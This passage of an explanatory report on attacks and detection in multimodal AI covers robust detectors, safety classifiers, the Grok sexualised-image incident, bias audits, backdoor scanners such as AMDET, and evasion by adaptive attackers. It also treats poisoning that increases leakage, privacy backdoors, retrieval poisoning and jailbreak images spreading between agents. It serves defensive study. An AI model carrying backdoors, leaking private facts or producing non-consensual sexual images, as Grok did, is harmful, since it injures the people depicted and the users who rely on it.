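
In the proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust for a photograph at distance ε if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. If a detector is robust for the red traffic light photograph at a distance of 8 brightness steps, the new classifier can correctly label any version an attacker has altered by up to 4 steps, without access to the original. If the detector accepts the altered image, the detector's label must be "stop",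 because 4 steps is within the 8-step range. If the detector rejects it, the new classifier searches all the images within 4 steps of the altered image for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the original is within 4 steps and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 steps from the original, so the detector's label for it must also be "stop".

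Engineers who design error-correcting codes rely on the same fact: a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. For a neural network, the resulting classifier is impractical because finding an accepted image among all those within 4 steps is computationally intractable. But it needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that current classifiers are limited by data rather than computing power. If so, a detector that implies an extremely robust classifier is suspect, even when that classifier would be too slow to run.

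He applied this check to 14 published detectors. The results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One detector for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images, was claimed to have 75% accuracy against perturbations of size 2.9 (measured as the overall distance between images, not the largest change to a pixel). If so, the proof implies that a classifier could reach 75% accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Another detector was claimed to withstand changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker can turn one digit into another with changes that large.

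Most of these claims come from tests on a fixed set of attacks, which fall far short of showing robustness to every perturbation within the budget. Detectors that do well against fixed attacks generally do much worse against adaptive attackers, who know the detector and design attacks to evade it. VALD's results cover three chosen attacks, Liang and colleagues leave attacks that specifically manipulate hidden states to future work, and Yin and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't adapt.

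Tramèr's proof also works in the other direction, so a classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a detector that is robust at ε, again with an impractical search. Progress on either problem would therefore be progress on the other. Methods with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier was right on 39% of images at a budget of 4 steps, and a certified detector achieved 37% at 8 steps. The proof rules out neither robust detection nor a detector that catches common, unadapted attacks, which may be most of what an insurer receives.

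It covers only attacks whose size can be measured as a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that going from the original to a third image by way of a second is never shorter than going directly. The usual measure of a patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, doesn't have this property. A note on a windscreen or a request divided between a picture and a sentence has no natural measure of size, so how hard such inputs must be to detect is still an open question.

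## Can biased and harmful outputs be detected?

An operator who can't tell whether an input is adversarial can still check the model's output before anyone sees it. This check doesn't depend on what caused the fault, because a violent picture breaks the same rule whether it came from a poisoned dataset, a jailbreak or an ordinary request.

People can usually judge a harmful output, such as a violent or hateful picture, by itself, but bias is often visible only across many outputs. Harm detectors therefore score each output, while bias tests measure how often something appears across many outputs. For example, one picture of a male doctor is no evidence that a text-to-image model favours men, because many doctors are men, but if the model draws a thousand doctors and 950 are men, that may well be evidence.

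### How a safety classifier works

A safety classifier is a detector for harmful outputs. Its developer starts with a written policy that lists the forbidden categories and sets their limits, for example whether a surgical photograph counts as gore. People label example images according to the policy, and the developer trains a model to reproduce their labels. For each new image x, the classifier computes a score s(x) between 0 and 1, and the system blocks the image if

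s(x) ≥ τ

where τ is the threshold, or cut-off. The operator can set a separate threshold for each category, and would probably accept far more false alarms for child abuse than for cartoon violence.

Many classifiers have fixed categories. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that NudeNet, a widely used classifier, covers only nudity. The paper instead gives a general vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, a written list of ten categories and asks it to answer yes or no to whether an image contains any of them. A developer can change the policy by rewriting the list, but still needs labelled images to measure the model's accuracy.

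The list includes political misinformation and intellectual property infringement, which a classifier often can't identify from the image alone. For example, a picture of a minister shaking hands with a criminal is misinformation only if they never met. An image-text classifier has more information because it also takes the user's request or the caption as input.

### How accurate are current classifiers?

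*SafeVision* (2025) introduces a classifier of the same name and compares it with four other models on its own test set. The paper treats "safe" as one of several categories, so its true positive rate for "safe" is the share of safe images that a model labelled safe. The detection and false positive rates below are 100% minus the published rates for "safe". Accuracy is the share of images each model categorized correctly.

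| Model | Detection rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVision | 89.4% | 2.0% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o | 92.6% | 17.6% | 83.4% |
| LlavaGuard | 82.0% | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| InternVL2.5 | 34.9% | 1.3% | 53.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 32.2% | 23.0% | 28.4% |

GPT-4o caught slightly more harmful images than SafeVision but wrongly flagged almost nine times as many safe ones. Every model had difficulty with hateful images. SafeVision categorized 57% of them correctly and GPT-4o 65%, though a system might still have blocked some of the others under a different category. SafeVision came out ahead, but the team that built it also built the test, and Llama Guard 3 may have done badly partly because its developers designed it for a different policy.

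*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compares three other classifiers with human labels. Two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe and settled their disagreements by discussion. Stable Diffusion's safety checker agreed with the final labels on 59.0% of the images, Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and Moderation API, a commercial-style service, on 89.2%. These figures don't distinguish unsafe images that were missed from safe images that were flagged.

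The two people didn't always agree with each other either. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.786. It is defined as

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of images on which they agreed and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If each of them called half the images unsafe, pₑ would be 0.5, and they would have agreed on about 89% of the images. Moderation API may therefore have matched the final labels about as often as the two people matched each other. A better classifier can't fix that kind of disagreement, although a clearer policy might.

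Tests also need safe images that resemble harmful ones. *FVH-Bench* (October 2026) uses 500 generated images that human reviewers confirmed as harmful and 200 benign ones in the same visual forms, so a classifier can't do well just by recognising the form. But 200 images are too few to establish a very low false positive rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1.5% of benign images would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 200. On a service that produces a million benign images a day, it would raise 15,000 false alarms daily.

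A published classifier may not work as released. The configuration file for ImageGuard, one of the classifiers tested in *FVH-Bench*, left out the setting that turns on part of the trained model. The testers restored the setting, but ImageGuard's developers haven't confirmed the repair.

### Grok in January 2026

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on his social network X. Users could ask the account to alter a photograph, and it posted the result. From late December 2025, many asked it to undress real women and children or put them in bikinis. In a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images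 of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about 3 million sexualised images, but its count also included men and children and covered 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images and classed 12,995 as sexualised. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which the group scaled up to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

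Several controls failed, and weak classifiers don't seem to be the main reason. According to Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026), xAI had a written policy against sexualising children, which the images apparently broke. But the company at first declined to block such outputs and said it would punish the users instead, according to an article reposted on SoylentNews. On 8 January, X limited image generation on the account to paying users, which reduced the number of images but didn't change what subscribers could request.

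On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing, as DW reported. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The block didn't cover Grok's own app or website. After the change, nine reporters tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), and it still produced such images even when they told it the person hadn't consented. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests, according to Android Headlines' *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions*, so other companies already had working controls.

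X also failed to remove many of the images. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the campaign group's sample were still on X. Engadget reports in *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* that images stayed available at their direct addresses after X had removed the posts. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that its safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025.

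Filtering outputs would have helped, but not enough at this volume. At SafeVision's error rates, the filter would have missed about 190,000 of the 1.8 million images it should have blocked, and wrongly blocked about 52,000 of the other 2.6 million. The service also needed to refuse the requests for such images.

People can usually judge a harmful output by itself, but the Grok case is a partial exception. A swimwear model who agreed to a shoot and a stranger whose photograph someone altered can look the same in the final picture. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the campaign group didn't examine the original photographs or the requests and didn't determine consent. Grok's operator was better placed to judge because it had both the photographs and the requests. Comparing the uploaded photograph with the output can show that the system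 removed someone's clothes, even if it can't show whether that person agreed.

Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation in January and was still deciding in October whether X had broken the law, according to its *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*. By then the company had also restricted the separate Grok service, and CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that UK users could no longer generate pornographic content there.

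### The EU ban on intimate imagery

The European Union responded by amending its AI Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports.

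The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans the sale or launch of a system if its purpose is to make such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it. The preamble lists refusal training, checks on requests and content classifiers among the possible safeguards. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The regulation doesn't set a minimum detection rate, so regulators and courts will have to decide whether, say, 89% is enough.

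The ban is much narrower than the range of Grok images that angered the public. For adults, the preamble excludes realistic images that show partial nudity but no intimate parts, so an ordinary bikini edit would generally fall outside the ban. A provider could therefore comply with the rule on adults and still allow many of the images in the January counts. The separate rule on children follows the definitions in an earlier EU directive.

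Enforcement has started slowly. On the ban's first day, nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule, since the Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce the risks of its services. The new rule also covers developers that aren't large platforms, but it too depends on enforcement.

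### Measuring a gap between groups

To find out whether its assistant favours cars outside villas over cars beside tower blocks, the insurer could count how often the assistant recommends replacing a dented door rather than repairing it. The gap in outcome rates is

Δ = P(replace | villa) − P(replace | tower block)

If the rates are 60% and 50%, the gap is 10 percentage points. The gap is not visible in any single estimate, because both recommendations are reasonable for many doors.

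An audit measures the two rates on a sample, so chance can create a gap or hide one. With n outputs per group and true rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the measured gap is

SE = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

Auditors usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a gap where none exists, so they report one only if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. They also want an 80% chance of finding a real gap, which is the test's power. For that, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the cut-off, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives

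n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 50% and 60%, this is 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385 outputs per group. With only 100 per group, the audit would miss the gap about 70% of the time. Detecting a smaller gap, such as 50% versus 55%, takes about 1,560 per group.

Reuters' tests of Grok show the same problem with a harmful output. According to Android Headlines, Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) later that month. The tests show that Grok was still producing the images, but the drop is only 1.6 standard errors, which is too small to establish that Grok had improved.

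The 385 outputs must come from different photographs. Running one photograph 385 times would measure only how much the assistant's outputs vary for that photograph. An auditor who tests many groups or occupations also needs more data, because 20 separate tests of a fair model produce one false alarm on average. The simplest correction for this raises the requirement from 385 to about 730 outputs per group.

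Testing with matched pairs reduces the number of examples needed. The insurer could edit each photograph so that the same car appears in front of both a villa and a tower block. If the assistant favours the villa in 11% of the pairs and the tower block in 1%, the gap is still 10 points, but about 92 pairs are enough to detect it. Pairing also prevents differences between the cars from distorting the comparison, since cars beside tower blocks in the original photographs may be older and cheaper to repair.

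### What audits have found

Kathleen Fraser and Svetlana Kiritchenko (2024) used this paired design in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models Using a Novel Dataset of Parallel Images*. They tested vision-language models on sets of nearly identical generated scenes that differed only in the person's apparent gender or race, and found significant differences in the models' answers.

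Radford and colleagues audited CLIP, an image-text encoder, when they introduced it in 2021. They had it classify 10,000 photographs of faces and added insulting labels to the choices, including names of apes and words such as "thief" and "criminal". CLIP gave a non-human label to about 14% of the photographs of Black people and to less than 8% of those of every other racial group. It gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. If about half the photographs showed men, that gap is around ten standard errors, far too large to be chance.

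Adding the label "child" led CLIP to put far fewer people under 20 in the crime-related and non-human categories. The measured bias therefore depends partly on the labels an application gives the model, so a developer who uses the same encoder with different labels has to test it again.

Auditors typically test text-to-image models by repeating a neutral request and counting who appears. For Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse*, Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass (2023) used Stable Diffusion to generate 300 pictures for each of 14 occupations. About 3% of the judges pictured were women, compared with 34% of judges in the United States. The margin of error with 300 pictures is about two percentage points, so the model clearly underrepresented women as judges. Developers have since replaced both that model and the original CLIP with newer models, whose gaps may be larger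 or smaller.

A person or a classifier also has to label the people in the pictures, and labeling errors can create a gap by themselves. If a classifier mistakes 10% of women for men and 2% of men for women, a set that is half women will appear to be 46% women. Han and colleagues recommend validating the evaluator separately from the generator for similar reasons. These labels record only how a person looks, and a generated person has no actual gender or ethnicity to check them against.

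### Which baseline?

Measuring bias in a model's outputs requires a baseline. The choice of baseline hardly matters for Stable Diffusion's images of judges, because the 3% share of women is far below both 50% and the actual 34%. But suppose women make up 85% of the workers in an occupation and a model draws women 85% of the time. The gap is zero relative to the workforce but 35 points relative to equal shares.

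People who favour equal shares argue that a picture generator doesn't have to reflect the current workforce. Its pictures go into textbooks and advertisements, where they influence which jobs people can imagine themselves doing, and copying today's workforce also copies the discrimination that helped to form it. This baseline needs no employment statistics, but it is harder to define with more than two groups, because somebody has to decide which ethnic groups to count and whether a group that makes up 1% of the population should appear as often as one that makes up 60%.

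The argument for using population shares is that they are accurate. A user who asks for a typical building site may want to see what one looks like, and a model that shows equal numbers of men and women gives a false impression. But it is hard to choose which population to use, because few requests name a country or a year. The share of women among judges differs between countries, and the share among young doctors can differ a lot from the share among all doctors.

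A third view is that a picture should, above all, match the user's request. If someone asks for a female surgeon, every picture should show a woman, and a historical scene should fit its period. A model that adds variety to every request will make errors. In February 2024, for example, Google suspended Gemini's generation of pictures of people after the model had drawn German soldiers of the Second World War as racially diverse. But a request such as "a doctor" doesn't specify gender, so this view provides no baseline for the requests that auditors usually test.

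If the request makes clear which shares are appropriate, it should take priority. Otherwise, choosing between equal and population shares is a judgement about what the pictures are for, which measurement can't settle. An auditor can at least publish the raw shares so that readers can apply either baseline. The insurer's case is easier because two identical dents should get the same estimate, whatever share of customers live in tower blocks.

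### Why filtering single outputs doesn't remove bias

A picture of a male judge breaks no rule, so a safety classifier would pass all of Stable Diffusion's pictures of judges, and the share of women would stay at 3%. Han and colleagues report that training a generator to please users, by optimising it for a reward score, can reduce the variety among its pictures for the same request without any of them being harmful.

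A filter can also add to bias if it removes one group more often than another. Suppose a model draws equal numbers of men and women, and the filter blocks a share r of the pictures of women and a share q of the pictures of men. The share of women among the pictures that remain is

(1 − r) / [(1 − r) + (1 − q)]

OpenAI observed this kind of difference in 2022, when it filtered sexual and violent images out of the training data for DALL-E 2. The filter reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. An output filter that removed pictures of women and men at those rates would leave a balanced set with 47.8% women. An audit would need several thousand pictures to detect a change this small, and the filter's detection rate and overall false positive rate wouldn't reveal it.

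A filter also affects the people whose requests it blocks. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, found that exaggerated safety measures made some models less useful. If a filter blocks harmless pictures of one group's clothing or weddings more often than another's, members of that group get worse service, and nobody can detect this from the published pictures. The operator can detect it by comparing false positive rates between groups, using the same formula and sample sizes as for any other gap.

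This comparison requires knowing who belongs to which group, but EU law gives special protection to data on ethnicity, health or sexual orientation. The regulation that introduced the ban on intimate imagery also widened an exception that permits, but doesn't require, the use of such data to find and correct serious biases. The exception now covers operators of ordinary AI systems as well as high-risk ones. They may use the data only if synthetic or anonymised data isn't enough, and must delete the protected data once they have corrected the bias.

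## Which risks cross from one phase to the other?

Chang and colleagues pair data-level risks with the training phase and model-level risks with the inference phase. Developers can use this pairing to see when a bad sample enters the pipeline, and so when a detector could first examine it. The pairing is a poor guide to when the harm appears, because all four risks do most of their harm at inference. The assessors wrote their verdicts before training began, but the unequal estimates those verdicts caused for cars beside villas and tower blocks appear when customers use the insurer's assistant. Similarly, a poisoned claim costs the insurer nothing until the assistant writes an estimate, and the photograph of the vintage car stays private until someone questions the model.

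The table below shows where each fault begins and when its harm appears. "Data" means anything the model learns from or consults, and "model" means its parameters and design.

| Where the fault begins | Harm appears in training | Harm appears at inference |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Wrong labels spoil a training run, and the developer notices before release | A backdoor from poisoned samples meets its trigger; a memorised photograph leaks; the model repeats a false document it has looked up |
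| Model | The model's design exposes the training samples of the organisations that contribute them | An adversarial input exploits a weakness in the parameters; a backdoor in downloaded parameters meets its trigger |

The least familiar case is a model design that exposes training samples. It can arise in federated learning, where several organisations train one model together, each computing parameter updates from its own samples and sending only the updates to a central server. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that a malicious server can choose a model architecture that lets it reconstruct the samples. Every sample is genuine, and the harm occurs before there is a finished model to query.

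### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

Someone who downloads a model, as the insurer did, has no training data to search for poisoned samples. That data may not even be poisoned, because an attacker who controls the training program can use the loss function to train in the unwanted behaviour.

*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker of this kind. Its scanner, AMDET, searches for backdoors in the text encoders of CLIP-style models. It uses the model's parameters and some ordinary prompts, but no training data or knowledge of the trigger.

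AMDET relies on what a trigger does inside the encoder. The encoder splits a prompt into N tokens and gives each one an embedding x. The average similarity between these embeddings is

Sim = (1/N²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Wang and colleagues compared 375 prompts that contained a trigger with 375 ordinary ones and found that the average cosine similarity between tokens was clearly higher when a trigger was present. The average also compares each token with itself, so if a prompt has three tokens and each pair has a similarity of 0.2, the average is 0.47. If each pair has a similarity of 0.7, the average is 0.8, which is typical of prompts that contain a trigger. Wang and colleagues trace the difference to attention, the mechanism by which each token's embedding draws on other tokens. Most attention in a clean model goes to the marker at the start of the prompt, but in a model with a backdoor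 most of it goes to the trigger, so every token takes on the trigger's content.

Trying every possible trigger would take far too long, since a vocabulary of V tokens allows Vᵏ triggers of length k. AMDET therefore searches for an embedding rather than a word. It inserts a list of numbers, v, near the start of 4,000 ordinary prompts and adjusts it to lower

L(v) = L_assimilation + λ L_deviation + γ L_anchor

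L_assimilation falls as the tokens become more alike. L_deviation falls as the prompt's embedding moves away from its original position. L_anchor falls as the embedding moves away from the one that a trusted version of the model, such as the official release, gives the same prompt. The constants λ and γ set the weights of L_deviation and L_anchor.

A successful search doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor, because clean models contain similar embeddings. In OpenAI's official CLIP, Wang and colleagues found one that made an image generator produce almost the same picture whatever the rest of the prompt described. This embedding resembles the accidental birthday-cake trigger in CC3M. To tell planted backdoors from accidental ones, AMDET examines how the loss changes around v. With a planted backdoor, the loss is smooth and curves upwards in most directions, while with an accidental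 one it is irregular. AMDET flags a model only if at least 80% of its curvature measurements are positive and v has the expected effect on nearly all test prompts.

The test covered 1,800 backdoored encoders and 1,800 clean ones that had been through ordinary fine-tuning. The ranges in the table cover attacks that tie the trigger to a text and attacks that tie it to an image. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision (the share of flagged models that had a backdoor), assuming each test used equal numbers of clean and backdoored models.

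| Encoder | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91–92% | 13% |
| LongCLIP | 95–98% | 13% |
| SigLIP | 79–80% | 0% |

A scan took about five and a half minutes on one graphics card. The results are good for a method that needs so little information, but the false positive rate is uncertain. Precision was 87% to 88% in the main test but 76% in a separate series of tests on CLIP with the same cut-offs. Unless the separate series contained a smaller share of tampered models, AMDET wrongly flagged more clean models there.

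AMDET needs the trusted reference. When Wang and colleagues left out L_anchor, it found none of the backdoors. AMDET is therefore best suited to checking a modified copy of a well-known model, and is less useful for a new model with no trusted predecessor.

They also tested an adaptive attacker who trained the backdoor to keep the tokens' embeddings apart. At the strongest setting, the backdoor still worked 97.5% of the time, and AMDET found 97.1% of the tampered models. Few detectors of poisoning or adversarial inputs have passed a test like this, though it covers only one way of adapting. AMDET only detects fixed text triggers that push every prompt towards one target, so it wouldn't find a backdoor that responds to a bumper sticker in a photograph. In a 2026 laboratory study, published scanners labelled most models with dormant backdoors as clean, according to Help Net Security's *This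 AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*.

### How tampering increases leakage

Private training data can leak at inference even without tampering, but an attacker who can add training samples can make the leak much worse. Tramèr and colleagues added eight poisoned images to CIFAR-10, or 0.02% of the training data, and then tested whether one chosen image had been in the training set. The poisoning raised the detection rate from 7% to 59% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

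A membership test depends on the difference between a model trained with the owner's original image and one trained without it. Effective poison increases that difference, much as one person's vote matters more when the other votes are evenly split. Adding many copies of the image would not work, because the model would memorise it whether or not the original was also in the training data, and the test could not distinguish the two cases.

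The effect was strongest on samples that had been safest before. With enough poison of this kind, the insurer's photograph of an ordinary dented door could become about as exposed as the one of the vintage car. A list of high-risk samples made before the attack could therefore miss the photographs that later leak.

Poisoned training data can also make it easier to extract other training text from a model. Tramèr and colleagues placed a secret six-digit number in the training text of a language model. An attacker normally needed a median of 9,018 guesses to find it, but adding 64 poisoned sentences reduced that to 230. More recently, *Loss Landscape Poisoning* reports extraction rates of 98% from vision-language models, though with far more poisoned samples.

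The risk also affects organisations that pool their data. Two insurers might train a joint model with secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic technique that lets them compute on their combined claims without seeing each other's. The technique hides the claims during training but doesn't check whether they are genuine. Tramèr and colleagues showed that a party controlling half the data could reduce the error rate of membership inference on all the other party's samples by a factor of eight.

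The poisoned samples weren't disguised, so a filter might catch some of them. Differential privacy gives a firmer guarantee because its limit holds for any training set, including a poisoned one. If δ is zero, a membership test's detection rate can't exceed e^ε times its false positive rate. With ε at 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detection rate is at most 0.27%. A detection rate of 59% at the same false positive rate would require an ε of at least about 6.4.

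Someone can also tamper with the model instead of the data. *The Poisoned Conversation* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) cites work on privacy backdoors, which make a tampered model leak the data it is later trained on. If the insurer fine-tuned such a model, filtering its 50,000 claims for false ones would not detect the tampering, because the fault would be in the downloaded parameters.

One paper shows that tampering can expose a conversation as well as a training set. It concerns unified multimodal models, which discuss text and generate images in the same chat. A tampered model invisibly marked its images if the user had earlier mentioned a particular private fact, such as a pregnancy, depression or a religion. If the user later posted such an image, the attacker could check for the mark to learn whether the user had mentioned that fact, even if the model had run entirely on the user's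 computer.

Detection averaged 70.0% at a false positive rate of 1% across 13 private facts and two open models. If 2% of users had mentioned a pregnancy, about 59% of the images flagged at those rates would come from those users. Unmodified models leaked little from the earlier conversation into their images, and what leaked was weak or visibly changed the picture. Braun and colleagues therefore give good evidence that a malicious supplier could make a model leak private facts through its images, but not that ordinary models do so.

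### Private photographs and poisoned documents at inference

A user's photograph can reveal private information without any tampering or memorisation. A customer who photographs a dented door may also capture a house number and a street sign. A vision-language model that can read both can state the address, even if neither the photograph nor the house was in its training data. A membership test would not detect this exposure, because it would correctly classify the photograph as absent from the training data.

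Deduplication and differential privacy don't help here, so the insurer would have to control what happens to the upload, for example by deciding how long to keep it and who may ask the assistant about it. Vassilev and colleagues make a related distinction in their index of attacks on generative AI, which lists "leaking information from user interactions" separately from membership inference and data extraction.

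Identifying a person can also depend on training. A model can read a name badge in any photograph, but to name a stranger from the face alone, it generally needs to have learned that face or be able to look it up. That is why, in Miao and colleagues' research, owners altered their photographs to try to disrupt fine-tuning, though this wouldn't hide a legible street sign.

Documents that a model looks up can cause harm at inference too. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a store of documents for material relevant to a user's question and gives the model that material with the question. The insurer's assistant might consult a store of repair manuals. If someone added a false manual saying that a certain car's doors can never be repaired, the assistant would recommend a replacement every time it retrieved the page, even if its parameters and training data were faultless.

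Sun and colleagues describe such stores as a system's memory and cite several attacks on them, including one that had a high success rate with only a few poisoned texts per question. Most of this research concerns text, so there is less evidence about poisoned images. But the survey includes a simulation of up to a million LLaVA-1.5 agents, programs that act on a model's output and exchange messages. An adversarial image in one agent's memory was enough to spread a jailbreak through the whole group. The image was an adversarial input when the first agent processed it and became a poisoned record once it was in the memory.

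A retrieval store can also leak, and Sun and colleagues list attacks that recover its private documents by questioning the model. A store is easier to repair than training data because deleting the false manual stops the assistant from retrieving it, while a finished model keeps what it learned from a poisoned sample even after the sample is deleted. But a store's contents can change every day, so a check before training or launch can't cover documents added later.

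### Harmless data that weakens safety

A fine-tuning set can make a model less safe even if it contains no poisoned or private samples. Chang and colleagues cite *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), in which Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson found that fine-tuning on harmless data can degrade a language model's safety. For example, the insurer's assistant might refuse fewer harmful requests after training on only honest claims.

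This case doesn't fit a division based on bad samples. The change begins with the data and appears at inference, but each claim is true and suitable for its purpose, so a filter that checks claims one at a time would have no basis for removing any. Fine-tuning adjusts the same parameters that earlier safety training adjusted, so learning the new task can disturb the model's safety behaviour. The insurer could detect the loss by testing the model on the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and comparing the refusal rates.

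### Rival classifications

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attacker acts, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge, so they don't have to assign each attack to a single level. The goals include making a system unavailable, making it give wrong results (a violation of integrity), compromising privacy and misusing the system. For generative AI, they list backdoor poisoning under both integrity and privacy, which fits the tampered models that reveal private data. They put tampering with a model before the user obtains it under its own heading, supply chain attacks.

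Sun and colleagues instead classify attacks by the flow of information they disrupt. At the model level, the flows are learning from training data, prediction from an input, and inference. By "inference" they mean working out private information from a model's outputs, not the phase in which people use the model. The system level adds flows between an agent and the applications it controls, between agents, and between an agent and its memory. The table compares how the three schemes classify the main cases.

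| Case | Chang and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor from poisoned samples | Data level | Backdoor poisoning, under integrity and privacy | Learning |
| Disclosure of a memorised sample | Data level | Membership inference or data extraction, under privacy | Inference |
| Photograph altered to fool a classifier | Model level | Evasion, under integrity | Prediction |
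| False document in a retrieval store | Not among the four risks | Indirect prompt injection, if it contains instructions | Memory |

To describe how attacks disrupt these flows, Sun and colleagues borrow a formula from communication theory:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

The Shannon–Hartley formula, C = B log₂(1 + S/N), gives the amount of information a channel can carry (C) from its bandwidth (B), signal strength (S) and noise strength (N). If the signal is three times as strong as the noise, C is 2B. If an attacker then triples the noise, C falls to B. When the formula is used as an analogy for attacks on multimodal models, an adversarial perturbation adds noise, a false caption weakens the signal, and an attack on a system's memory reduces the bandwidth. The analogy is meant to aid interpretation. Nobody measures the S and N of a vision-language model this way, so the formula can't predict how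 well an attack or a detector will work.

Separating model from system is more useful in practice, because the best fix for a fault in one can be in the other. Sun and colleagues tested defences against jailbreak images and found that the strongest perturbations succeeded 100% of the time without a defence. Compressing the image as a JPEG reduced the success rate to 32.5%, a separate filter on the model's outputs reduced it to between 2.5% and 5%, and the two together reduced it to 2.5% or less. The output filter gave most of the protection, even though the weakness was in the model.

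Vassilev and colleagues' scheme is the most practical of the three for an insurer planning checks for deliberate attacks, because it records both when the attacker acts and what the attacker wants. It doesn't cover the assessors' unintended bias, which Chang and colleagues' scheme includes.

### Do model failures begin in the data?

Chang and colleagues conclude that adversarial weaknesses and unreliable generation are "rooted in deficiencies at the data level", because training sets cover some concepts too thinly or unevenly. If they are right, a developer could prevent many inference-time failures by filling gaps in the training data.

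The claim is almost certainly true in a weak sense, since a model learns its parameters from data, though they also depend on its architecture and the loss it was trained to minimise. The stronger claim is that better coverage would remove the failures even if everything else stayed the same. The evidence for this comes from examining which concepts change when a trained model fails. Such evidence can show that a model relies too much on the sky to identify aeroplanes, but not that a shortage of other aeroplane pictures caused the reliance. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a concept may not reveal the root cause, and leave causal analysis to future work.

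Showing causation requires retraining. If D is the original dataset and D′ is the same dataset with the gap filled, the effect of the gap is

effect = P(failure | trained on D) − P(failure | trained on D′)

The architecture and training method must stay the same, and the probabilities should be averages over several runs. Suppose the insurer has few claims with cars beside tower blocks, and its assistant misjudges 20% of such photographs. After the insurer adds 2,000 such claims, correctly assessed, to the training data, the error rate falls to 12%. Part of the improvement might come from having more data, so the insurer should also train a model with 2,000 extra claims of the usual mix. If that model misjudges 18% of the tower-block photographs, better coverage explains about 6 of the 8 points.

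The insurer could also run the reverse experiment, keeping the data fixed and changing the architecture or the loss. If the errors fell just as far, the gap in the data would not be the only cause, and filling it might not be the cheapest remedy.

Huang and colleagues have already done this kind of experiment for poisoning. They removed the patch backdoor by filtering the data and retraining. The evidence for bias is mixed. The insurer's skewed verdicts would be a clear fault in the data, but Radford and colleagues reduced CLIP's insulting labels for young people by adding the label "child", without changing the training data or the parameters. Part of that harm therefore came from the design of the application.

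The claim is weakest for adversarial inputs. Tramèr's argument that a lack of data limits current classifiers gives it some support, but a model can need more data without having gaps in particular concepts. A model could train on a balanced set of traffic lights in every colour and setting and still answer "go" at a red light after an attacker altered the pixels. The explanation remains a hypothesis until someone fills the supposed gaps, retrains the model and repeats the attack.

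## Can one detector cover both phases?

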